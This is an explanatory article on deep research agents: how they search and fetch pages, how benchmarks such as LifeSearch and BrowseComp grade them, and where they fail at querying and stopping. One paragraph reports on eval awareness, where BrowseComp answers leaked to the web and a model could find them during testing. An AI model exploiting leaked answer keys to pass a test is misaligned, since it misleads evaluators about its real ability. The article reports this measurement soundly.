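# Deep research agents that combine web search and document parsing: capabilities, limits and the need for domain data

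## What a deep research agent is and how it works

A deep research agent is a language model that repeatedly searches for and reads sources, then writes a report with citations. An ordinary chatbot uses only the language model, which takes in text and generates more text from patterns in its training data. The model alone therefore has no information about later events and can state falsehoods as fluently as facts. The agent also has two tools. A search tool takes a query and returns ranked results, each with a title, an address and a short extract called a snippet. A fetch tool takes an address and returns the content of that page or file. A program called the harness gives the model its tools, instructions and a budget, carries out each tool call the model writes, and feeds back the result. The user types one question, waits some minutes and gets several pages of prose with references.

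The idea behind deep research agents predates the commercial products by three years. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to use a text-only browser by typing commands to search, follow links, quote passages and stop. The model composed its answer from the passages it had quoted, and OpenAI required those citations so that people could check the claims. Raters preferred the best model's answers to those of its human demonstrators 56% of the time. Citron (2024), in *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini*, announced a Google feature that drafts a research plan for the user to revise or approve, then searches repeatedly, basing each search on what it has already found. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) followed in February, announcing a version of the o3 model trained on browsing tasks. It took 5 to 30 minutes to answer a question.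 General models have since replaced specialised ones for this work. *Deprecation notice*, an OpenAI email that a user reposted on the company's forum, set July 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for the specialised o3 and o4-mini deep research models in OpenAI's developer service. OpenAI's current documentation directs developers who want multi-step research to its general model GPT-6.2 Astra with web search switched on.

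### A minimal formal model

Products from OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and Elicit differ in speed and citation style, but according to *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) they increasingly share one loop of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesising. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, reduce that loop to three actions:

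A = {web_search, web_fetch, stop}

At step t the model has in front of it a history

hₜ = (q, o₁…oₜ, a₁…aₜ₋₁)

where q is the question, the o's are everything the tools have returned so far, and the a's are the actions already taken. From the history the model produces its next action. With web_search it submits a query and receives k results, each a triple of title, address and snippet. With web_fetch it submits an address and receives the page's content. The documents add up to an evidence pool D = {d₁, …, dₙ}, and after the stop action the model writes the report

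r = f(q, D)

Here f is the model, including the numerical weights it learned in training. The equation doesn't restrict the model to writing what D supports. Where D lacks evidence, the model can fill the gap with something it picked up in training and state it confidently. A statement or reference that is false or has no support in the sources is usually called a hallucination.

According to Yu and colleagues, a report should base its facts on the evidence pool D, deal consistently with sources that disagree, and complete the task in the question q. The first two requirements take D as given, so an agent can meet both even if it never found the most important study. Only the third, which compares the report with q, could reveal that omission.

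The three actions do not include planning, because the model plans in its own working text between tool calls. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) uses a longer list (plan, search, read, analyse, synthesise) in which every action updates a "research state" that holds the plan, the evidence and the intermediate drafts. The longer list is closer to what a user of Google's product sees. The short list is easier to audit because each search or fetch leaves an input and an output in the trace, the full record of an agent's steps, tool calls and results.

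### One question from start to finish

As an invented example, suppose the question is whether making city buses free reduces car traffic, and eight studies on the open web have measured this.

The model first plans to find out which cities have tried free buses, what happened to car traffic there, and what else changed in those cities at the same time. For the second item, it searches for "free public transport effect on car traffic" and gets ten results. The top result is a newspaper article whose snippet mentions a 10% drop in driving. The model instead picks the fourth, a PDF of a city's own evaluation, although its snippet contains almost no information.

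The fetch tool downloads the file. A parser, software that turns web pages, PDFs and scans into text a model can read, then extracts the words. According to the evaluation, car traffic fell by 3%. The newspaper's 10% turns out to be the share of new bus passengers who used to drive. The model records the 3% figure and its source, along with a brief mention of a second city where traffic did not fall.

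Its next query names that second city, which it found in the PDF, so nobody could have written the query at the outset. *Deep Research* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes this dependence in its definition, in which the queries for each part of the plan are a function of the plan, the current subgoal and the evidence gathered so far.

According to Anthropic's documentation, *Web fetch tool*, Claude models can use the tool to fetch only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, whether from the user or from an earlier tool result. Anthropic restricts fetching this way to reduce the risk of leaking private data. The model therefore cannot guess an address. Unless the user provides the address, the model has to reach a document through a search result or a link on a page it has opened.

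After six searches and twelve fetches, the results contain nothing new, so the model stops. A harness can also force it to stop. WebGPT's browsing ended when the model issued the end command, reached the maximum number of actions, or collected quotations up to a maximum total length.

Suppose ten of the twelve documents are ordinary web pages and two are research papers. According to Anthropic's documentation, an average page is about 2,500 tokens (the word fragments that models read) and a research paper in PDF is about 125,000, so the ten pages come to 25,000 tokens and the two papers to 250,000. OpenAI limits the context window for its web search, the text the model can work with at once, to 128,000 tokens, which one such paper would nearly fill. In practice, then, the history hₜ, which holds everything in the formal model, has to be shortened. WebGPT started each step with a written summary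 as its only memory. Anthropic's newer fetch tool lets the model write code that filters a document before the text reaches the model. *OpenSaC* (2026), a programming library, takes this further. Merging lists of results or filtering passages needs no new decision from the model, so the library groups such operations into programs, and the model doesn't have to read the intermediate output.

At the end, the model writes four pages and cites ten of its twelve documents. OpenAI's search tool likewise lists every URL it consulted separately from the citations in the text, which are usually fewer.

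### What changes when the model can search again

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program compares the question with a collection of documents and gives the closest matches to the model, which then uses them to answer. The retrieval usually happens in a single pass. In the notation above, D depends only on q, whereas in the agent's loop it also depends on what the earlier documents contained.

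A chatbot that searches once works like RAG, but with a search engine instead of a document collection. An older version of OpenAI's guide describes a mode in which the model sends the user's query to search and returns a response based on the top results, without planning. Such a chatbot would quite likely answer the bus question with the newspaper's 10% and attach a citation.

The essential limitation of RAG is that it retrieves in a single pass. A single pass over the live web would still miss the second city, and an agent can search a closed archive repeatedly. Yu and colleagues instead attribute RAG's weakness to its reliance on fixed, pre-indexed collections, a limitation that many RAG systems do have.

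In *Deep Research Agents*, written for doctors, Wong, Ong and colleagues (2026) call the loop an incremental advance. They argue that the architecture continues established RAG techniques, and that the novelty lies in the layer that coordinates planning, retrieval and tools. This seems right as a description of the parts, but it doesn't establish how much better the results are, which depends on whether the extra searches find things the first one missed.

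Deep research agents are also slower. Wong and colleagues put a typical run at 5 to 30 minutes, compared with seconds to a few minutes for a chatbot with single-shot retrieval. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), a system for automated scientific work, includes both a single-shot agent, which confirms definitions and looks up published statistics, and a deep research agent, which writes structured literature reports. The directing model was free to choose between them during the experiments. It called the single-shot agent more often and used the deep research agent in only one trial.

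### Finding a fact and writing a synthesis

Researchers use "deep search" for a related task that needs the same tools. A deep search agent looks for one hard-to-find fact, such as the month in which the city with the lowest fares in a certain 2019 survey abolished them. Each question has one right answer, and its writer can make it harder by chaining more clues together. Yu and colleagues give deep search and deep research agents the same set of actions. The two kinds of agent differ in their output, which is a short answer for deep search and a long report for deep research.

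*From Simple QA to Deep Research* (2026) explains why writing a report differs in more than length from following a chain of clues. The sub-questions of a report have to serve a common goal and fit together into an argument, while a chain of clues only has to lead to an answer. A report also needs a scope that is neither so broad that the research never ends nor so narrow that the task becomes a checklist. Two reports on free buses may both be acceptable even if they share few sentences.

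*Characterizing Deep Research* (2025) defines the task by its difficulty rather than by whether it produces a report. Answering must require many pieces of information, and finding, processing or combining them must take real reasoning. The paper suggests typical thresholds of 20 pieces of information, at least 10 search queries and more than ten minutes of an expert's time. Under this definition, looking for a fact could count as deep research if it took enough work, but the bus question would not, since it took only six searches.

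### How researchers grade a report

A program can easily mark a short answer by comparing it with the reference answer, allowing for differences in spelling and format. Reports are hard to mark this way, as *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) points out, so graders check them against a list of rubrics. A rubric is one requirement that a good report should meet, marked as met or not met. For the bus report, one rubric might require the 3% figure, another a mention of the city where traffic did not fall, and a third some attempt to separate the effect of free fares from that of more expensive parking. A report that meets 15 of 20 rubrics scores 75%, with no credit for good points that the rubrics don't cover.

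Marking long reports by hand is slow, so researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that marks reports against rubrics and also gives graded scores. DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 report-writing tasks in English and Chinese, measures a report's quality (coverage, depth of analysis, instruction following and readability) separately from its citations.

Agents whose reports get similar grades can differ a good deal in how they produced them. Yu and colleagues ran two agent frameworks on DeepResearch Bench and had GPT-5 check the traces for synthesis errors. The quality scores were fairly close, 0.54 and 0.48 out of 1, but GPT-5 found 44 of the first framework's runs free of such errors and only 13 of the second's. The first framework also ran on GPT-5, so the model was judging its own work, which may have inflated the gap.

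Two further measures are recall, the share of the relevant items that the agent found, and precision, the share of the found or cited items that are correct or relevant. In the example, there are eight studies of free buses, and the report cites six of them among its ten sources. Its recall is 6/8, or 75%, and its precision is 6/10, or 60%. Either measure is easy to raise if the other is allowed to fall. A report that cited 40 sources, including all eight studies, would have 100% recall but only 20% precision, while a report whose only source was one of the studies would have 100% precision but only 12.5% recall.

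The same arithmetic works for statements. If the bus report attaches citations to 50 statements and the cited sources support 40 of them, its citation precision is 80%, which any reader with access to the sources can check. Recall is harder to measure because someone must already know about all eight studies, and for most questions on the open web no such list exists. Researchers therefore use lists compiled by specialists. Loke and colleagues, whose work Wong and colleagues summarise, compared several agents with a published systematic review of myopia risk, so the agents could not be penalised for missing a relevant study that the reviewers had also missed.

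## What agents achieve with only search and page reading

*LIFESEARCH* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, August 2026) tested twelve models on 203 report-writing tasks, about half in Chinese and half in English. All the models ran in the same harness, with only a search tool, a fetch tool and the ability to run code. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest at 63.4%, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 56.1%. The other ten scored between 34.7% and 49.7%.

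### The tasks and the scoring

Experts created the tasks by turning crowd workers' requests into self-contained research questions. In one, a student wants a comparison of tuition fees, grades and SAT results at two American universities, with conflicts between sources flagged. In another, a planner needs five years of population figures for the Chinese city of Kunshan, with a note wherever the statistical definitions changed.

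The experts wrote 4,014 rubrics, about 20 per task. Roughly 40% of the rubrics name a particular number, event or document, so a fluent overview of the topic will fail many of them. Each rubric also has a weight w between 0 and 1 for its importance. The score on task q is

s_q = (w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

where y is 1 if the report meets the rubric and 0 if it doesn't. A model's overall score is the plain average of s_q over all the tasks.

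Suppose the report on free buses is graded on four rubrics: the 3% figure (weight 1.0), the city where traffic did not fall (0.8), the effect of more expensive parking (0.5) and a table of cities (0.2). The weights add up to 2.5. A report missing only the table and one missing only the 3% figure both meet three of the four rubrics, but the first scores 2.3/2.5, or 92%, and the second scores 1.5/2.5, or 60%.

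Wang and colleagues print excerpts from four graded reports, all of which scored lower than the percentage of rubrics they met. A report comparing two modes of the software platform Dify met 14 of its 18 rubrics (78%) but scored 60%, so the rubrics it missed carried more weight on average. An agent that gets the easy details right and misses the important ones would produce this result, but four examples are too few to establish a pattern.

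An LLM judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored the reports and agreed with human experts on about 84% of 402 rubric decisions. If it misjudged met and unmet criteria at the same rate, a perfect report would score only about 84%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's 63% would correspond to a true score of about 70%. These figures are only illustrative, because the judge may be stricter or more lenient than people. The ranking of the models is more reliable, since people who ranked reports from seven of the systems on 30 tasks put the same four at the top, in the same order, as the judge did.

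The formula also doesn't penalize length, and a longer report has more chances to meet a rubric. GPT-5.6 Sol's reports averaged about 23,700 characters, nearly twice the length of Claude Opus 5's, so some of its lead may come from length. But length can't be the main explanation for the scores in general, because Tencent's Hy4 Preview came third with reports of about 10,000 characters, shorter than those of several models it beat.

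### Results by domain

| Domain | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Best of the other ten | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic and professional literature | 67.8% | 60.7% | 51.4% | 36.0% |
| Policy and government data | 65.6% | 58.2% | 52.9% | 35.1% |
| Technical tools | 65.6% | 59.7% | 51.9% | 32.7% |
| Companies and competitors | 62.9% | 52.4% | 48.2% | 32.8% |
| Financial markets | 60.7% | 55.7% | 48.1% | 32.4% |
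| Industry news | 59.5% | 52.6% | 51.0% | 36.5% |
| Everyday facts | 58.3% | 53.7% | 51.9% | 39.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's scores in its best and worst domains differ by less than ten points. It scores lowest on everyday facts, but that domain has only nine tasks. Scores vary more between individual tasks. It averaged below 50% over three runs on 41 of the 203 tasks, or one in five, so a regular user would get a poor report fairly often.

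Agents lost some points for reasons that have little to do with research ability. GPT-5.6 Sol and ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro sometimes asked a clarifying question instead of starting work. In a commercial product, the user would have answered, but the harness had no user, so the run could end without a report.

A different problem arose in a task that asked for a profile of a software repository as of July 20, 2026. DeepSeek-V4 Pro ran the task in August and got its numbers from a GitHub interface that returns only current values, so it reported 103,146 stars where the rubric's example was 99,065. It disclosed the date mismatch but still failed the rubric on dates. A better model might have looked for an archived copy of the page, though one may not have existed.

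Other omissions are harder to excuse because the task stated what was required. Asked for papers on winter wheat, Hy4 Preview listed one with "spring wheat" in its title. According to Wang and colleagues, reports more often covered the broad topic but left out a requested value, date or source.

### Do more steps make better reports?

GPT-5.6 Sol took an average of 86 steps per task, more than twice as many as any other model. Each step was one decision by the model and could include several tool calls. Models that took more steps tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.76 across the twelve models (1 would mean identical rankings and 0 unrelated ones).

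It is tempting to conclude that the other models should just search more. But the twelve models differ in much besides their number of steps, and a more capable model may both search longer and write better reports. The test includes three pairs of older and newer versions:

| Older and newer version | Steps per task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 | 12.1 → 39.0 | 41.9% → 56.1% |
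| GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 | 11.0 → 22.3 | 37.1% → 49.2% |
| Hy3 and Hy4 Preview | 31.0 → 40.0 | 38.9% → 49.7% |

In each pair, the newer version took more steps and scored higher. The extra steps may have caused the improvement, or the developers may have improved both the model's judgment and its persistence. Hy3 took more steps than GLM-5.3 but scored ten points lower. Steps also include running code, so the count doesn't measure searching alone.

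Comparing runs instead of models can reverse the relationship. *OpenResearcher* (2026), an analysis of over 97,000 research runs, found that failed runs used 71.7 tool calls on average and correct ones only 38.4. Difficult questions take longer and fail more often, so it would be just as wrong to conclude that searching does harm.

Separating the two explanations requires holding the model fixed and changing only how much it may search. OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many models, reports such a test on its *BrowseComp* results page, using questions with short answers. With Perplexity's search engine, Claude Opus 5 answered 35.8% of them correctly when limited to one turn, 66.5% with five turns and 89.0% with 25. More searching clearly improves results in this setting, although the gain per extra turn falls from almost eight percentage points between one and five turns to about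 one point after that. Wang and colleagues ran no such experiment on reports. Extra searches probably help there too, up to a point, but the correlation of 0.76 can't establish how much.

### BrowseComp and its history

BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in April 2025, has 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find but easy to check. One published example asks for a humorous fictional character who sometimes breaks the fourth wall, has a backstory involving selfless ascetics, and had a TV show with fewer than 50 episodes between the 1960s and 1980s. The answer is Plastic Man. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), the question writers checked that ChatGPT and an early version of OpenAI's deep research agent failed, and that another person could not find the answer within ten minutes.

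*LoHoSearch* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a rise in BrowseComp scores from 30% to over 90% in about ten months, ending in May 2026. In June, R&D World (2026) listed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 at 88.0% when working alone and 93.3% as a team of agents. OpenAI's September announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives that model's score as 91.5%. LLM Reference's *BrowseComp*, a tracker that copies developers' figures, lists similar scores for the newest models, with Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 92.1% in October and Meituan's LongCat-2.5 at 91.9% in November.

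Differences of about a point between BrowseComp scores mean little. *Jais 3* (2026) notes about its own comparison that scores from different harnesses are not strictly comparable. For instance, Moonshot allowed its model up to 500 steps, and Meituan allowed up to 1,024 rounds. The test is also becoming less useful for comparing the strongest models. Anthropic included a BrowseComp section in its July report on Claude Opus 5 but by September had left it out of the report on Claude Fable 5.1.

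Even small models now do fairly well. *Bathys* (2026) presents a model with 9 billion parameters that scores 66.5%, 48 points more than the general model it is based on. Training a model specifically to search can evidently improve its results a lot, even without a specialist data source.

### Why hidden facts are easier than reports

Kimi K3, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol score 91.2%, 90.8% and 90.4% on BrowseComp, but 45.8%, 56.1% and 63.4% on LifeSearch. The order reverses, and the gap between the highest and lowest scores grows from 0.8 to 17.6 points. Differences between the harnesses may explain part of this, but BrowseComp scores near the ceiling are a poor guide to the quality of reports.

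Agents score lower on LifeSearch, at 63% or less, because they often miss individual requirements, not because each report has many of them. LifeSearch gives partial credit, so an agent with a 90% chance of meeting each requirement would average 90%. If a report had to meet all 20 of its requirements to count as correct, the same agent would succeed only 12% of the time, assuming the chances are independent.

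A better explanation is that a BrowseComp question states the conditions its answer must meet, so the agent can check a candidate against every clue and keep searching if one doesn't fit. Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of adding such a check. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 67.1% on BrowseComp in a harness that cleared old tool results when they took up too much space, and 72.9% when an added step checked whether the answer met all the conditions. A report writer has no complete list of conditions. For example, one rubric in the task about the two universities requires the report to use the average of the two ends of the SAT range as its midpoint, and to state that rule. The experts classed this as an implicit requirement, so rereading the question would not necessarily reveal it.

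Short answers are also easier to combine than reports. On LoHoSearch, Zhao and colleagues' own set of hidden-fact questions, a single attempt by DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right 9.3% of the time. Taking the most confident of 16 answers raised this to 24.6%. With reports, choosing the better of two can still leave out half of what the reader needs, because that half may be only in the other report.

Models also answer some benchmark questions from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested models on BrowseComp with all tools removed, and the best, MiniMax M2.5, answered 44.5% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. The paper also introduced 335 new human-written questions that depended on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. Without tools, every model scored below 2% on these. With search, scores were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although people needed similar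 effort for both sets. So part of a high BrowseComp score comes from models using the web to confirm answers they partly remember. Memory helps less with facts such as a tuition fee for a particular year or a city's latest population count.

Scores also depend on how the questions are chosen. People tend to write questions about things they have heard of, which leaves fewer candidates to rule out. For LoHoSearch, Zhao and colleagues instead used a program to pick obscure Wikipedia entries linked by clues that many other entries also satisfy. GPT-5.5, which R&D World lists at 84.4% on BrowseComp, answered 34.7% of the 544 questions correctly with a search tool and a page reader. No other model reached 16%. These scores are low partly because the researchers discarded questions that an earlier model repeatedly answered correctly. For 29% of the questions, human checkers also could not completely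 rule out a second valid answer. Even so, the drop is far too large to call finding hidden facts a solved problem.

Leaked answers matter much less. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that BrowseComp answers have spread to the public web through papers, blog posts and GitHub issues, where a model can come across them during the test. When Anthropic corrected for further cases of this kind, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell only from 83.97% to 83.73%.

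### Comparison with people

The best agents are much better than people at answering questions about hard-to-find facts. *BrowseComp* (Wei et al., 2025), the OpenAI paper that introduced the test, reports that people solved about 29% of the questions they tried and could give up on one after two hours. Claude Opus 5 solved 89% in OpenRouter's test, with an average generation time of 1.9 minutes per question. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the people because the model was trained on a large part of the web and may have remembered some answers, though this makes no difference to a user who only wants the answer.

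Wang and colleagues had people write the rubrics, label the judge's test cases and rank the finished reports, but they give no scores for human-written reports on the same tasks. The 63% score therefore shows how much is still missing from the agents' reports, but not whether a competent analyst would do better or worse in an afternoon. Building the benchmark took more than 4,500 hours of human work, or about 22 hours per task, so the rubrics are demanding, and an analyst with less time would surely miss some of them too.

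The LifeSearch results also don't include the newest models, because Wang and colleagues ran the test in August, before GPT-6 Astra was released. Astra scores only 1.1 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on BrowseComp, but scores on that test are so close to the maximum that a larger improvement would not show. OpenAI reports a rise from 65.7% to 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use where scores have more room to increase. Astra probably writes better reports than its predecessor, but neither test can measure how much better.

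### Time and cost

In OpenRouter's test, Claude Opus 5 with 25 turns cost $0.99 per question. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.4% at $0.50 per question, and DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 77.0% at less than $0.08, though on a sample of only 100 questions. Costs were low because the models read search excerpts and never opened a page.

Work on full web pages costs more. Browser Use's *Claude Fable Sets High Score on BU Bench* reports a cost of $580.87 for Claude Fable 5 to run 100 tasks on live websites, or about $5.80 per task. The tasks include filling in forms as well as finding information.

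Wang and colleagues don't report costs for LifeSearch, but they do report how much text each model generated. GPT-5.6 Sol generated 51,500 tokens per task, mostly working text and tool calls, which would cost about $2.60 at GPT-6 Astra's price of $50 per million output tokens. Input can cost much more than output because the model processes its history again at every step. With 86 steps and an assumed average history of 50,000 tokens, it would process 4.3 million input tokens, which would cost $43 at Astra's full price of $10 per million. Developers usually pay a lower rate for text the model has already processed, so the real bill should be well below that.

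## How agents search and when they stop

The agent in the bus example had to write queries, choose among results, revise its search and decide when to stop. Agents make mistakes at each of these steps, and the kinds of mistakes vary a lot between models.

### Turning a question into queries

Search engines do poorly when the query is a whole research question. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, measured this with 830 BrowseComp questions and a fixed collection of 100,195 web documents. People confirmed that the collection contains the evidence for every question, about six documents each. Most of the other documents are decoys that the researchers found by searching the web for parts of the questions. With the full question as the query, the best search engine tested, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which compares texts by meaning, returned 47.7% of the evidence in its top 100 results.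 BM25, an older method that matches words, returned only 4.7%.

With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, GPT-5 wrote about 22 queries of its own per question and got five results for each, so it saw at most about 110 documents. It found 79.0% of the evidence. With BM25, it made 23 searches and found 61.7%. The improvement is larger with BM25, probably because BM25 needs queries to contain words that occur in the document, and an agent can find those words in earlier results.

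An agent can also keep rewriting its query without making progress. In one trace that Yu and colleagues describe, an agent had to identify a band and its music video. It searched for bands with "Saint" in their name, for videos about a mother's grief and for various national tragedies. It never opened a page or found a candidate, and it ended by admitting failure.

*Characterizing Deep Research* measures how many of a task's necessary queries an agent issues. These are the minimal set required to find and extract the requested information. The paper's benchmark, LiveDRBench, has 100 tasks, many of which the researchers made by working backwards from a known answer. For example, they took a paper that lists a material's measured properties and asked which material has those properties and which paper reports them.

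| Agent | Necessary queries covered | Queries that built on earlier results | Independent queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 66.0% | 34 | 64 |
| DeepResearcher (open source) | 53.4% | 5 | 5 |
| Perplexity | 52.0% | 15 | 25 |
| Google Gemini | 46.8% | 39 | 24 |

From tests of four agents, all from 2025, the researchers conclude that agents cover only about half of the necessary queries and that the breadth of the search is the bottleneck. The table supports the second conclusion only in part. OpenAI's agent issued the most independent queries and had the best coverage, but DeepResearcher covered more than Gemini with about a sixth as many queries, so which queries an agent issues evidently matters as much as how many. The coverage figures also depend on the minimal set of queries being the only sensible route, because an agent that finds the same fact another way would seem to have missed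 a query it didn't need.

### Choosing results and reading past the snippet

Some agents rarely open the documents they find. They read the search snippets and, if the answer isn't there, write another query. Chen and colleagues tested how much opening documents helps GPT-4.1. When the model saw only the first 512 tokens of each result (a few paragraphs), it answered 35.4% of the questions correctly. With an extra tool for opening whole documents, it answered 43.6% correctly, although it opened fewer than two per question. The gain might have been larger if the answers had been further down, because for 86.5% of the questions the first 512 tokens of at least one document already contained the answer.

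A weaker model, Qwen3-32B, got the same tool and used it on roughly one question in four. Its accuracy rose by about one point.

Opening every page isn't a good solution either, because each one takes up space in the agent's history. *CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that selects more of the text for the agent. Its search tool finds 300 promising passages, reorders them with a second model, and returns the most relevant snippet from each of the top ten. The agent can then ask for the text around any snippet. With a plain passage search, a 30-billion-parameter model answered 62.6% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions. Reordering and snippet selection raised this to 70.8%. The score reached 80.1% when the agent could also expand snippets and the harness stopped repeating ones it had already shown.

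### Revising a failed search

FutureSearch's *How Deep Research Agents Fail* describes a task that asked an older version of Perplexity's agent for the UK's total excess deaths per million by the end of 2023. The agent ran essentially the same search six times, when it should have switched to a structured dataset such as Our World in Data.

OpenAI's agent gave up too soon on a different task, which asked for the original source of a claim that the United States needs over 200,000 more cybersecurity workers. A news article had credited the website CyberSeek, but the agent couldn't read CyberSeek's interactive map. It named the wrong source, even though it had earlier mentioned the right one, which was job-postings data from the company Lightcast. Perplexity's agent kept searching and found the Lightcast data.

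An agent might repeat a failing search because it doesn't notice that the results are useless, or it might notice and carry on anyway. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested which was happening. Their agents had eight actions to answer a two-step question from a small set of paragraphs. In some runs, the researchers replaced every result with a paragraph from an unrelated question. They also asked the agents whether each result was useful, usually on a copy of the conversation so that asking wouldn't influence the run.

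The agents called 97–100% of the failing source's results useless, so they noticed the failure. But after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of the questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions. It answered only one of them when left alone, but got 114 right when the harness forced it to answer there.

Telling the agents their budget didn't solve the problem. Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters waited until their last action to answer. When the budget was doubled from eight actions to sixteen, they waited until the sixteenth and were right no more often. A harness that forced the model to answer after five useless results in a row worked better, raising every model's success on a failing source. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model tested that, without prompting, based its decision to stop partly on its own judgments. Across a mix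 of working and failing sources, the rule raised its success only from 63% to 65%, while Haiku's rose from 50% to 60%.

This experiment rewards answering from memory, which would be a bad habit in a deep research agent because its reader wants sources. A version that also gave the agents a second, working search tool is closer to deep research. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B switched to that tool after the first useless result. Llama-3.1-8B had switched by its fourth action on only 17% of the questions.

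### Deciding that the evidence suffices

For questions with one right answer, *DRNOISE* (2026) defines sufficient evidence exactly. Let Ω be all the ways the facts could stand, K(hₜ) the true facts that the agent has read by step t, and g the rule that turns a complete set of facts into an answer. The answers that are still possible are

C(hₜ) = { g(ω) : ω ∈ Ω and ω is consistent with K(hₜ) }

The agent has enough evidence when C(hₜ) has exactly one member. Suppose the question is which of three cities abolished bus fares first, and the agent has read that city A did so in 2013 and city B in 2018. Cities A and C are both still possible answers. Any reliable page showing that city C abolished fares after 2013 would leave A as the only possible answer, even if the page didn't give the year.

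No agent can compute this set on the open web, since it doesn't know every possibility or which pages are true. *HALT* (Roh and Han, 2026) instead uses a list of the claims that an answer requires. Its program ends the search only when the collected evidence supports all of them. On three sets of multi-step questions, this cut redundant searches and largely preserved accuracy. But someone has to supply the list, and drawing one up for a report is a large part of the research.

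Tasks that ask for a complete list of items have a similar difficulty, because nothing marks the last item as the last. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 900 tasks designed to test whether agents can produce exhaustive lists. LiveDRBench has 20 such tasks. One asks for all animated films, excluding anime, that run 80 to 85 minutes and have a Rotten Tomatoes score of at least 95%. Each task typically involves checking 80 to 140 candidates, of which 8 to 30 qualify. *Characterizing Deep Research* reports that OpenAI's agent had a precision of 81% on these tasks but a recall of only 53%. The work is tedious but the method is obvious, so the agent probably stopped too early, though it may also have wrongly rejected some qualifying items.

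Newer models can stop early too. *CAVEAT* (2026) tests agents on shopping tasks in which the store controls what appears first. In all 50 of its failed runs on the hard tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped on the first of 88 pages of results and bought an acceptable product, although the best one was on a later page. The same model averaged 86 steps per task on LifeSearch, so it does search at length on other tasks. On the shopping tasks, it had found a product that met the request, and nothing on the page suggested there was a better one.

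Agents search too long in one experiment and too briefly in another. Both results make sense if agents stop when they find something that looks like an answer. Zhang and colleagues have some direct evidence for this. They compared runs at the same step, all with a useless latest result, and found that the unaided open models were more likely to answer if an earlier result had been useful. A long series of useless results made them no more likely to stop. An agent that behaves this way would keep searching a source that returns nothing useful, and would accept the first plausible figure from a more productive one.

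Better prompts don't seem to be enough to keep agents from stopping too early. In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026), a research agent tended to write its report after one quick pass, and a rewritten prompt changed where it began but not how readily it finished. Adding an outer program that could block it from stopping made the agent search further, but in one of the runs it still ended up with the answer it had started from.

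### Traces of two small models

Yu and colleagues counted these mistakes in full traces. They ran GPT-5-mini and the open model MiroThinker-30B in the same harness, mainly with search and fetch tools, on 403 questions. These came from BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-zh, the text-only part of GAIA (multi-step questions for general assistants) and XBench-DS, a Chinese set that calls for repeated rewording of queries. GPT-5 read each trace alongside the correct answer and labelled what had gone wrong. Added up over the four sets, the labels are:

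| Label | GPT-5-mini | MiroThinker-30B |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 113 | 198 |
| Stopped too early | 174 | 18 |
| Relied on snippets | 38 | 34 |
| Poor queries | 67 | 79 |
| Overlooked useful results | 6 | 50 |
| Stuck on a side track | 5 | 26 |

(MiroThinker-30B's column adds up to 405 because some runs have several labels and others have none.)

Overall, GPT-5-mini mostly stopped too early or skimmed, while MiroThinker-30B kept searching but wrote poor queries and often overlooked useful results it already had. On BrowseComp, however, poor queries were the most common error for both models, occurring in 41 GPT-5-mini runs and 47 MiroThinker-30B runs.

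The labels are also of limited use as evidence. GPT-5 assigned them with the correct answer in front of it, and its instructions defined success as retrieving everything that answer required. Error-free runs and correct answers were therefore bound to correlate, so the strong correlation that Yu and colleagues report is weak support for their categories. When a run's label doesn't match its result, the label is doubtful. On XBench-DS, GPT-5 judged that GPT-5-mini had stopped too early in 75 of 100 runs, yet GPT-5-mini answered 41 questions correctly, including at least 16 of those 75. It may have known or guessed those answers, or it may have searched enough.

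For MiroThinker-30B, Yu and colleagues also counted tool errors at every step:

| | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-zh | GAIA | XBench-DS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total steps | 4,666 | 6,170 | 4,362 | 4,376 |
| Wrong tool for the action | 434 | 286 | 1,227 | 650 |
| Wrong tool for the subject | 72 | 426 | 1,163 | 369 |
| Website blocked the agent | 392 | 437 | 30 | 268 |
| Tool that doesn't exist | 109 | 70 | 232 | 236 |
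| Malformed query | 84 | 6 | 180 | 15 |
| Irrelevant query | 30 | 36 | 169 | 22 |
| Other | 41 | 48 | 144 | 66 |
| Steps free of tool errors | 75.1% | 78.8% | 27.9% | 62.8% |
| Correct answers | 17.0% | 42.0% | 63.1% | 73.0% |

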